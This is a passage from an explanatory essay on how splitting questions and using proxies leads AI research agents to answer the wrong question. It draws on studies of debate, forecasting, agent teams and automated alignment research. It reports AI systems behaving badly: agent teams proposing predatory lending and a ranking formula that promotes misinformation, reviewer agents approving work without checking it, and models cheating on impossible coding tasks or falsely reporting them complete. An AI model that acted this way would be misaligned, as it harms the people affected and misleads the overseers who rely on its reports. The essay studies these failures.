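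Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A *prover*, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and an *estimator*, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that subclaim. Bob can respond to an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, by giving low probabilities to Alice's subclaims. Alice can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Bob wins if neither player can find a mistake.

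Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps that must all be right. If each step is 99.9% likely instead of certain, the chance that all of them are right falls to about 37%, so the argument is unstable. The case for a program that passes many overlapping tests is more stable, since doubts about any one test hardly matter.

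The method rejects a correct claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. This is a drawback, but a reasonable one when fallible people have to judge the steps. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

Obfuscation makes it hard to tell whether an answer is true, which is a separate problem from meaning drift, where the answer is to a different question. The mayor's four bus statistics would do very well in a prover-estimator debate, because the records are good and each claim is easy to check. The debate would confirm that boardings rose and complaints fell, but the mayor would still not know whether people without cars can reach work. An argument can also be obfuscated while keeping the question as the mayor meant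 it. For example, a thousand-step argument that the estate's residents can reach the business park by eight might have one wrong connection hidden in it.

Barnes and Christiano deliberately kept disputes about meaning out of their debate experiments. Debaters who weren't sure what a physics problem meant could ask a "question-definer", who decided what it meant without seeing the debate. An AI assistant given a vague request has no question-definer unless the asker takes that role.

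They did have to deal with ambiguity inside the debates, since a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and choose its meaning later. For AI debaters, their solution was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it meant. A research assistant could use the same idea. If the agent counting robberies isn't sure whether to include the jeweller's, it could ask a saved copy of the planner.

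### Forecasters who couldn't see the main question

In a more recent experiment, AI agents worked on sub-questions without seeing the question each came from. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*) built a system that wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would act by a certain date. For a random 500 of these, an agent wrote a few sub-questions whose answers would help forecast the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast each sub-question. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question using the original research and the new material.

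The agent that wrote the sub-questions was told that the colleagues answering them would not know the main question and could not ask for explanations. It therefore had to define every relevant term, supply background, and state exactly how each sub-question would be resolved. By writing the context into each sub-question, the agent put the defenders' reply into practice.

Bosse and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

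$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Adding the sub-questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better), or about 6%. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from their 500 questions, the forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the samples. The paper calls the improvement significant, but 94.4% is just short of the usual 95% standard.

The improvement came entirely from better *calibration*. When forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. *Refinement*, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. So the sub-questions seem to have helped only by correcting forecasts that were generally too high or too low.

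Blind workers can therefore contribute usefully to a forecast, but the study doesn't show that their blindness does no harm. The forecasts with sub-questions benefited from extra research, most of it done two days later, and the same effort on the undivided question might have helped as much. The last model also saw the main question and was told to use the sub-forecasts only if it found them helpful. It could ignore a sub-question that missed the point of the main question, though it might still have given too much weight to several forecasts based on the same evidence.

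The main questions were also unusually easy to split without changing their meaning. The system had written 14,073 candidates and kept only those that other agents rated highly for clarity and for being possible to resolve. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the final questions were sound. Someone who asks whether a neighbourhood is safe hasn't screened the question this way. To measure how withholding context affects the answers, researchers would have to give two groups of agents the same sub-questions and equal research time, but tell only one group about the baker.

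## When each part is answered correctly and the whole is wrong

A worker who has never heard of the baker may misunderstand a sub-question and count the wrong robberies. But a report can also be wrong when every worker understands and correctly answers their sub-question. This second kind of mistake is hard to find because the sources support each answer.

### A wrong plan, carried out faithfully

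A search agent asked to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, must find his father and then his father's mother. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes two attempts at this question. In both, a planner wrote the sub-questions and a very small language model (1.7 billion parameters) looked up the answers.

The question was about Hugh's paternal grandmother. When a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the planning, the system looked up Hugh's father and then the father's mother, and correctly named Margaret Montgomerie. When the small model also did the planning, the system looked up Hugh's mother, correctly found Anne Livingstone, then looked up her parents and answered "Helenor Hay". Every lookup was accurate, but the small model's plan followed the mother's side of the family instead of the father's.

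The searchers couldn't have detected the bad plan, because each received only its own sub-question. The model that wrote the final answer received the original question along with every sub-question and reply, but it still gave the wrong name. So showing the original question to the last model in the chain doesn't guarantee that it will catch a bad plan.

Cai and colleagues tested which role matters most by varying the size of one model at a time on 3,869 factual questions, most of which require linking several facts. The table shows how often the final answer exactly matched the reference answer.

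| | With the 1.7-billion-parameter model in this role | With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Planner (small searcher throughout) | 27.9% | 39.2% |
| Searcher (large planner throughout) | 39.2% | 41.8% |

A better planner added about 11 points and a better searcher fewer than 3. Cai and colleagues conclude that splitting the question is the bottleneck. This is probably right for questions like these, but the planner also reads the replies and decides when to stop, so some of the 11 points may come from those jobs. The planner that confused the two grandmothers was also far smaller than the models in commercial research products, and the questions all had known answers in a fixed collection of Wikipedia pages. A vague question gives a planner more ways to go wrong, but the study didn't measure how much more often planners fail on vague questions.

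The same experiments also support splitting questions. All six models scored 4.5 to 8.6 points higher with separate planning and searching than as single agents. For the smallest models, some of this gain may come from Qwen3-32B, the larger model that wrote the final answers in the divided system. The comparison is cleanest for Qwen3-32B itself, which improved from 31.4% to 36.9%.

### Failures that users can see

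A user who gets the answer "Helenor Hay" has no sign that anything went wrong. *SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls such an output *silent-wrong*, meaning that the system reports it has finished but the content is incorrect. It calls a failure *detectable* if part of the task never finishes or something the user asked for, such as a chart, is missing.

Chen and colleagues tested spreadsheet agents on 221 tasks. They started with a single agent and added a manager that splits the instruction into subtasks, a reviewer that checks each action, or both. These are the results with GPT-5-mini:

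| | Correct | Silent-wrong | Detectable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 55.2% | 33.0% | 11.8% |
| With manager | 56.6% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| With reviewer | 59.7% | 35.3% | 5.0% |
| With both | 58.4% | 23.5% | 18.1% |

The manager made no significant difference to how many tasks the system got right, but it cut silent errors by about a quarter. Most of the errors it removed became visible failures, and a user would much rather learn that a job is unfinished than rely on a wrong total. This result is evidence against the idea that splitting a task always hides mistakes. The benefit may not carry over to research, because a search for the wrong parent usually finishes without trouble, whereas a spreadsheet subtask can get stuck.

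The reviewer raised the number of correct results, but users still got a plausible but wrong spreadsheet in 35% of tasks. It compared each action with that action's stated purpose, so it could accept an action that achieved the wrong purpose. Chen and colleagues also tried a reviewer that checked after every action whether the whole subtask was complete. It rejected 76% of actions, mostly because later steps remained. This broader check probably works better once the subtask is finished.

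Stronger models don't necessarily make fewer silent errors. The full system left wrong values in roughly 30 of the 221 spreadsheets with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-5. GPT-5 failed less often overall, and many fewer of its runs stalled. Unfinished runs fell from 59% of failures with GPT-3.5 to 30% with GPT-5, while wrong values rose from 24% to 34%.

### Conditions that no part contains

Suppose the mayor's assistant asks one agent whether any bus from the estate reaches the business park before eight, and asks another whether any bus between the two places costs €2 or less. The timetable agent finds an express that arrives at 7:40 and costs €4. The fare agent finds a €2 bus that arrives at nine. Both agents correctly answer yes, but the mayor wanted a single journey that met both conditions. Residents still can't make that journey, and neither agent was asked to check for it.

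*Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists subgoals that ignore a task's main constraints among the ways agents fail. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence by comparing single agents with teams built from the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, on ten consulting jobs and two software projects.

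Each consulting team had managers, specialists and interns who communicated by email. The single agent received a list of roles and was told to imagine the discussion. Shen and colleagues based the jobs on real enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. In one job, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and notices that its most profitable customers often come from lower-income households and certain minority communities. The lender Countrywide Financial once paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending.

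Seven models graded each proposal for business effectiveness and for how well it followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written specification of how Claude should behave. The paper calls the second measure an ethics score. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* reports that on the bank task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team of agents scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed programmes to improve borrowers' finances. The team proposed using low-income postcodes to find customers, offering them automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the scheme to regulators.

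Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals get very high ethics scores, but this explains only part of the difference. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the single agents' advantage across the ten consulting jobs fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original 1-to-7 scale.

Crowdworkers also found the gap when they rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. They judged what each proposal would do if carried out, ignoring any reassuring language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the model graders. Removing refusals hardly changed the human result. Shen and colleagues note that the raters were not ethicists and that only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters is unknown.

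The consulting jobs are nevertheless an awkward example of meaning drift. The bank asked for higher profits, and the team gave it a plan to raise them. The single agent answered a different question, though it did so openly and for good reasons. The condition the team neglected came from Anthropic's specification, not from the client. These jobs show that a team can lose a principle that its members follow when they work alone. This is a serious safety problem, but it is not quite the same as the mayor's problem.

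### A limit on misinformation, lost between coders

The two software projects are closer to the mayor's case, because each written brief contained both the goal and the condition. In one, agents had to build a system that picks 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5% of the list. The researchers gave false articles more views on average, so the two aims conflicted. The other project was a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the policy had to keep down both costs and missed cases.

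A project manager split the brief into tickets for the coders. In one run of the news project, the coder writing the evaluation script received no instructions about misinformation and devised a strategy that maximized it. The coder asked a colleague to approve the script, as the rules required. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm for its own part but approved the script without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests, which a script that promotes false articles can pass, and approve the work without comparing it with their own.

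The code shows how completely a condition can disappear. Let $m$ be an article's estimated misinformation score, $e$ its predicted engagement and $c$ the model's confidence. One single agent and one team ranked articles by

$$\text{single agent: } e\,(1 - 0.7\,m), \qquad \text{team: } 0.7\,m + 0.3\,c.$$

The single agent's formula ranks an article lower if it looks false, while the team's formula ranks it higher. The team's list was 88% misinformation and attracted 4.1 million views, while the single agent's was 20% misinformation and attracted 2.7 million. Another member of the team had written documentation that listed minimizing misinformation as a goal, but it gave the limit as 20% instead of the 5% in the brief. The single agent also exceeded the 5% limit, so keeping the whole task with one agent helped but wasn't enough.

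The next table shows how scores changed when a team of agents replaced a single agent. All scores run from 0 to 1. The last column repeats the ethics comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consulting jobs | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | no significant change in the gap |
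| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

For the software projects, the ethics score is the rescaled share of misinformation or of missed sepsis cases, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a proposal. The gaps in these projects are much smaller than in the consulting jobs.

Shen and colleagues don't claim that every team behaves this way. With Opus 4.5 the gap nearly vanished on most tasks, possibly because of additional safety training. They also found no gap with two OpenAI models, but this isn't reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly. They tried 90 versions of the consulting team, with different sizes and chains of command, and found that structure mattered much less than the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics.

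It's also uncertain how much of the gap comes from splitting the work. In the consulting teams, agents that raised ethical concerns often got no reply, and the others eventually stopped writing to them. That could happen even if every agent had the full brief. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among language models can by itself magnify their individual biases or overturn their preferences. Researchers could test this directly by writing the misinformation limit into every ticket and measuring how much of the gap remained.

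Still, the lost limit in the news project has a simple remedy, which is to make someone responsible for testing the finished system. The team had a dataset that labelled which articles were false, so running the system on it and counting the false articles in the top 50 would have revealed the problem. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, which reports an informal experiment in which a team drifted and a single agent did not, suggests making one agent responsible for keeping track of the whole.

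### Combining answers as if they were independent

Two of the mayor's original statistics, the rise in boardings and the fall in cost per boarding, depend on the same count. The city calculates the cost per boarding by dividing its costs by the number of boardings, so if the new ticket machines count some passengers twice, both figures improve. An assistant that treats them as independent evidence will be too confident that the network is working.

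*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this concern to the much higher-stakes question of whether the next AI model is safe. A leading proposal is to have AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to answer it, with each generation of agents studying the next. The research would end in an overall estimate of the probability that the new agent is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). That is a narrower question than whether the model is safe, since a model could be dangerous without scheming.

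Researchers can't answer even the narrower question directly, because they can't safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and see what it does. So they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, and models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the new model. Bowkis and colleagues call this a *fuzzy* task, one without clear criteria for success, and they think human judgment of such tasks is often systematically wrong. Agents that learn from human approval would then make the kinds of mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss.

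The argument holds even if every individual result is correct. Ten papers might each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If their errors are independent, together they are very strong evidence. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is false, they can all be misleading at once.

A simpler, invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10% of systems are unsound, and there are four checks, each of which passes 95% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones. A system passes all four. If the checks err independently, the probability that it is unsound is

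$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2^4}{0.1 \times 0.2^4 + 0.9 \times 0.95^4} \approx 0.0002, \text{ or } 0.02\%.$$

Now suppose the checks share one flaw, so that they always pass or fail together. The last three checks then add nothing to the first, and the probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.023, \text{ or } 2.3\%.$$

The risk is about a hundred times higher, although the prior, the accuracy of each check and the four results are all the same.

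Real checks are rarely copies of one another, but even a partial overlap in their errors can make passing them much weaker evidence of soundness. Suppose 5% of unsound systems pass every check because of a flaw the checks share, and the checks otherwise err independently. Each check can still pass 20% of unsound systems overall, so testing the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal the overlap. After four passes, the chance that a system is unsound is about 0.7%, roughly 30 times what it would be if the checks were fully independent. Six more passes from checks with the same flaw wouldn't reduce it. If only 0.1% of unsound systems passed because of the flaw, the chance after four passes would be about 0.04%. To know how much to trust the combined result, we therefore need to estimate how often the checks fail together, which is harder than estimating how often each one fails.

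Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such overlap. Agents can share weights, training data and the biases of the system that scored them in training. Human reviewers can share blind spots, and whole fields can share assumptions and methods. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the overlap. Suppose three papers each have an even chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. The errors in any two papers are independent, yet all three papers are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three errors were independent. Relying on a few key papers would make the combining easier, but the answer would then depend on who chose them.

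### Whether splitting helps with a fuzzy question

Splitting a question into sub-questions, as in factored cognition, is a standard proposal for supervising work that people can't judge as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the sub-questions will be fuzzy too. "Is the next model scheming?" might lead to "How relevant is this experiment on a deliberately flawed model?", and experts could easily disagree on the answer. Misjudging the relevance of one important experiment can make the whole assessment wrong.

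They concede that splitting is still useful if people can judge each piece more reliably than the whole, but say nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment research. They object mainly to how existing methods put the pieces back together. In the original version of debate, for example, the pieces form a deductive argument, so the conclusion follows if every step is true, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

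The argument's several premises have different amounts of support. The spreadsheet study by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence that models make overlapping mistakes. GPT-5 failed 86 of the 221 tasks, GPT-5-mini failed 92, and both failed the same 83. Independent failures would be expected to overlap on about 36 tasks. However, some tasks are harder than others, and people might have failed many of the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues claim that research by AI agents will be more correlated than research by people. Supporting that claim would require a comparison with people, which the spreadsheet study doesn't provide.

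Bowkis and colleagues' premise about undetected errors is also hard to test, because researchers can only report errors that somebody has detected. They cite Claude Opus 4.7, which by default tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely said it had completed such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but not that reviewers miss it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch.

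They also argue that alignment research can't rely on later work to correct its mistakes. Physicists had time to discard the luminiferous aether, a medium they once thought carried light, but a developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. This is persuasive for behaviour that appears only when a model has a real opportunity to do harm, but less so for ordinary faults, which a developer can often find by first using the model in a limited setting. So the argument gives good reason to distrust an assessment that simply multiplies its evidence together, but it doesn't establish how wrong such assessments usually are.

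One remedy they mention is to map which pieces of evidence depend on which others, using a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram that attaches probabilities to those dependencies. Another is to look for evidence that could only be wrong for a different reason. In the invented example, a fifth pass from a check with the same flaw as the other four would leave the risk at 2.3%, while a fifth pass from an independent check would cut it to 0.5%. The mayor could therefore learn more from having someone count passengers on a few buses than from several more statistics from the same ticket machines.

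## Answering an easier question than the one asked

The mayor wanted to know whether people without cars can reach work. The assistant instead answers a *proxy question*, "Did boardings rise?", because the city records boardings but not who can get where. Counting passengers by hand would give the mayor a more reliable figure for boardings, but it wouldn't answer the original question.

Using a proxy is often sensible and needn't mislead anyone. Suppose the assistant writes, "I couldn't find out whether people on the estate can reach the business park by eight. Boardings rose by 9%, but they could have risen even if the estate lost its bus." This narrows the question honestly, because the mayor knows what is still open and can decide whether to pay for a survey. If the assistant does the same research but writes, "Boardings rose by 9%, so the network is working," it has replaced the original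 question with the proxy.

A line in an appendix, such as "We measured success by boardings," isn't enough, because it names the proxy without explaining what it leaves out. A full explanation prevents a false belief, but the mayor also needs a useful answer and may say that boardings don't provide one.

### Switching questions without noticing

People also answer easier questions than the ones they hear, often without meaning to. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this *attribute substitution*, in which someone asked to judge one attribute instead judges a related one that comes to mind more easily. In the online text of his lecture for the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, Kahneman (2018) gives the example of estimating how many long-distance relationships break up within a year. A person may answer according to how easily they can think of couples who broke up quickly.

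In a 1988 experiment, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked college students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the last month. When the happiness question came first, the two answers were almost uncorrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66. Kahneman's explanation is that the dating question brought up students' feelings about their love lives, which they then reported when asked about life as a whole.

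Later research casts doubt on whether the effect is usually so large. A 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi, cited on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, found that earlier survey questions had only a small, inconsistent effect on judgments of well-being. Two tests have also failed to support a related claim, that people judge their whole lives by their current mood. Replication Index's *Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm* reports that a major attempt to replicate the main 1983 study failed. The blog Data Colada describes a test with 90,000 observations in which weather had basically no effect on life satisfaction. That test used the whole year, though, while the original study chose days when the weather should have affected people's moods most.

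Another of Kahneman's experiments tests substitution more directly. Graduate students in psychology read a sketch of a student called Tom W., who was tidy, wrote dully and liked corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled their typical students. A second group ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying each, and a third estimated the size of each field. Because the sketch came from unreliable tests, the second group should have relied mostly on size. The experimenters had made Tom resemble students in the smaller fields, so rankings based on size would have run opposite to the rankings by resemblance. But the average rankings by likelihood and by resemblance had a correlation of 0.97. Averages can't show that every student substituted resemblance for likelihood, but it is hard to explain such a close match any other way.

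Kahneman thinks educated people asked about probability in such experiments are unlikely to understand the question differently. In his view, "they simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one."

These experiments suggest a risk for whoever reads a language model's report, though they can't explain why the model switches questions. A mayor who reads that boardings rose by 9% may feel that the network is working, even if the report includes a warning. The assistant can reduce this risk by putting the unanswered question before the boardings figure.

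### The right answer to the wrong problem

Statisticians distinguish errors of the first kind, such as detecting an effect that doesn't exist, from errors of the second kind, such as missing a real effect. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) added a third kind, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem."

In one of Kimball's cases, a researcher telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to test whether two correlations were equal. Neither wanted to spend time on the details, and the statistician recommended a standard method. When they met later at a seminar, the statistician learned that both correlations came from the same observations and had a variable in common. The recommended method was wrong because it assumes that the correlations are independent, and a different test existed for this situation.

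In another case, an engineer brought a busy statistician a list of 19 particle sizes and explained that the equipment couldn't measure anything smaller than 0.7. The statistician handed over an article about samples with missing small values. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and recorded what percentage were larger than each of 19 chosen sizes, so the data were the percentages, not a sample of sizes. The mistake was discovered only because one of the engineer's calculations gave a value far outside the range of a table in the article. Kimball remarks that it could easily have gone unnoticed forever.

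Kimball blames poor communication. Researchers may leave out the background because they think a statistician wouldn't follow it, or because their own ideas aren't clear yet, and statisticians don't ask enough. The students who ranked fields for Tom W. heard a clear question and answered a different one. But Kimball's statisticians mostly answered the question they were asked, like a librarian who gives Taylor's inquirer the address he requested. An AI assistant can fail in either way, and asking about the purpose of a request helps mainly with the second kind of failure.

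Experts sometimes prefer the easier question. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* says many statisticians pursue "mathematically tractable alternatives" to what researchers need to know, even in some cases where standard methods could have dealt with the real question. An article in the magazine Significance quotes the statistician George Box's distinction between two approximations. The "big approximation" replaces the problem someone wants to solve with one that statistics can handle, and the "small approximation" is whatever it takes to solve that second problem. A research agent can easily spend all its effort on the small one. It might check three sources to establish that boardings rose by 9% and not 8%, while its report omits the much larger error from using boardings at all.

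### Rigor and relevance in forecasting

Forecasters have had to think harder than most people about proxy questions. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, so the tournament can use only questions that will have clear outcomes.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A rigorous question will have an indisputable answer by a certain date. A relevant one addresses what policymakers care about, such as whether the Chinese political system is robust or what Putin intends. Rigorous questions tend to be about small things, and Tetlock admits that any one of them can seem unimportant. Spanish bond yields, for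 example, reveal little about whether the eurozone will survive. Warren Hatch, chief executive of the company Good Judgment, gives a business example in Luckbox. Managers want to know what market conditions will be like after the pandemic, but forecasters can more easily predict the average US tariff on Chinese imports on January 31, 2022.

Tetlock mentions critics who compare forecasting tournaments to the drunkard who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Researchers know how to measure accuracy but know much less about how to measure the quality of a question, so they focus on accuracy.

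People may not answer the question asked, even if it is rigorous. One tournament question was whether Swiss or French medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters had strong feelings about a broader question, "Did Israel kill Arafat?", so they answered that instead and said no. The best forecasters considered several ways polonium could have got there, and gave higher probabilities. The investigators did find evidence of polonium, which, as Tetlock points out, doesn't show that Israel killed him.

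### When an accident settles the question

Proxy questions can also go wrong after everyone has agreed on the wording. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* uses the term *spurious resolution* for an outcome that fits a question's wording but not its intention. Its example, adapted from a Good Judgment question, is whether an incident in the South China Sea will kill anyone by 2018. The question is presumably meant to be about conflict over the disputed waters, but it would also resolve as yes if a warship accidentally ran over a fishing boat and killed someone. The mayor's question about complaints has the same weakness, since complaints would also fall if the city closed the telephone line.

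Counting only deaths from hostile action would make the question more relevant, but somebody would then have to decide whether the captain meant to hit the boat, and two governments would probably disagree. Any change that makes the question more relevant can also make it less rigorous. A reasonable compromise is to list the most likely accidents in advance and exclude them by name.

Parallel Forecast also warns about *trivial pathways*, where the answer depends mostly on something uninteresting. Someone might ask when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human, hoping to learn about progress in reasoning about physics. If few researchers enter the annual competition, the answer depends mainly on whether anyone with money and skill takes an interest. This failure requires no unusual event, so rereading the wording for loopholes won't reveal it.

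### Many small questions in place of one

Tetlock's remedy for the trade-off is the *question cluster*, a set of rigorous questions that each help a little in answering a bigger one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, forecasters could estimate the chances of a clash with Japan around disputed islands, interference with US naval forces, a dispute over fishing rights, and a rise in defence spending. Someone then has to judge how much more likely each event would be if China were becoming more aggressive than if it weren't. Events that are about equally likely either way don't help answer the bigger question, however dramatic they are.

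The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a government may act for a separate, temporary reason each time, so four such incidents needn't mean it would choose aggression when something big is at stake. Tetlock agreed that a cluster doesn't prove this, but said it shifts the probabilities in one direction. So a cluster doesn't have coverage, and an assistant that uses one should report a probability rather than a verdict.

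It is also unclear how to get that probability. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, how precise questions bear on vague ones is an unresolved problem. The paper suggests using diagrams of probabilities, like the Bayesian networks already proposed for safety evidence. These would have to allow for overlap, as when one quarrel over a reef causes both the naval clash and the fishing dispute.

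Tetlock describes two other ways to keep a proxy close to the question. One is for people on opposite sides of a debate to propose the questions and say in advance how far each answer would change their minds. This makes it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result as irrelevant, though Tetlock doubts that famous commentators would take part, since they have little to gain. The other, suggested by Drazen Prelec of MIT, is to have forecasters predict whether a panel of experts will say, at the end of the year, that Russia has become more aggressive. The panel's verdict can be checked even though "aggressive" is still vague. However, forecasters are then predicting opinions, and the experts could all be wrong.

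### Measuring how much a proxy keeps

In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify how much a proxy reveals. The main question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Each gave a probability for the main question, then suggested earlier events, at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with definite answers.

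Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about extinction if it did or didn't happen. From these estimates the researchers calculated the question's *value of information*. Let $U$ be the main event and $c$ the event in the proxy question. Then

$$\mathrm{VOI}(c) = P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U\mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big),$$

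where $D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ measures how far a forecast moves from $q$ to $p$. This is the average change in belief, weighted by how likely each answer is, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. Dividing by the most that anyone could learn, $-P(U)\log P(U) - P(\neg U)\log P(\neg U)$, gives the share of the uncertainty that the proxy removes.

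Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, gives a similar measure that is easier to work out by hand. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a panel will judge China more aggressive next year, and a 40% chance of a naval clash before then. If the clash happens, the forecaster would raise the 30% to 45%, and if it doesn't, lower it to 20%. These numbers fit together, since $0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.30$. The expected squared error of a forecast $p$ is its variance, $p(1-p)$:

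$$\text{before: } 0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.21,$$
$$\text{after: } 0.4\,(0.45 \times 0.55) + 0.6\,(0.20 \times 0.80) = 0.099 + 0.096 = 0.195.$$

Knowing the panel's verdict would reduce the error from 0.21 to zero. Knowing about the clash reduces it by only 0.015, so the proxy provides about 7% ($0.015/0.21$) of the reduction a full answer would. The institute's formula gives 5.8% for the same numbers. The forecaster is still close to 50% after moving from 30% to 45%, even though that move sounds large.

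McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative ($p = 0.025$). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a feeble response, removed 6.34% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question, about solving the alignment of superintelligent AI.

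This is decent evidence that asking experts what would change their minds produces better proxies than choosing popular questions. The comparison wasn't very demanding, though, since people on the platforms weren't trying to write questions about extinction risk. Only eight people did the rating, they spent at most a minute on each forecast, and they predicted how they would change their minds, which may differ from how they actually would. The ninefold advantage is also a ratio between small numbers. Even with more than 20 expert interviews, the best proxy left over 93% of the uncertainty unresolved.

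Turning the experts' ideas into checkable questions sometimes changed them a good deal. One expert suggested the development of AI that plans and understands its strategic situation, a category defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The final question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. Wording may even affect whether forecasters think an event makes extinction more or less likely. In this study, experts thought extinction more likely if AI systems seriously restricted people's rights or finances in some country, one kind of "warning shot". In another Forecasting Research Institute study, a largely overlapping group thought extinction less likely after warning shots that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because society might respond. The institute suggests that the different wording could explain the opposite results,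 but so could the small number of forecasters.

An assistant can use the same method before it spends an hour on a proxy. It can ask the mayor, "How likely is it that the estate has its early bus if boardings rose, and how likely is it if they fell?" If the mayor gives the same number twice, boardings are useless as a proxy. The method works only once the mayor has settled on a definite question. Several proxies may overlap, so the assistant should also ask about them in combination, as McCaslin and colleagues did with sets of four questions.

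A proxy can also be informative without affecting the decision. In the earlier example, the mayor should keep the new network only if the chance that residents can reach work is above two-thirds. A statistic that could move the mayor's estimate from 60% to 55% or 65% is informative, but the mayor would restore the old bus in both cases.

### Research agents that settled for less

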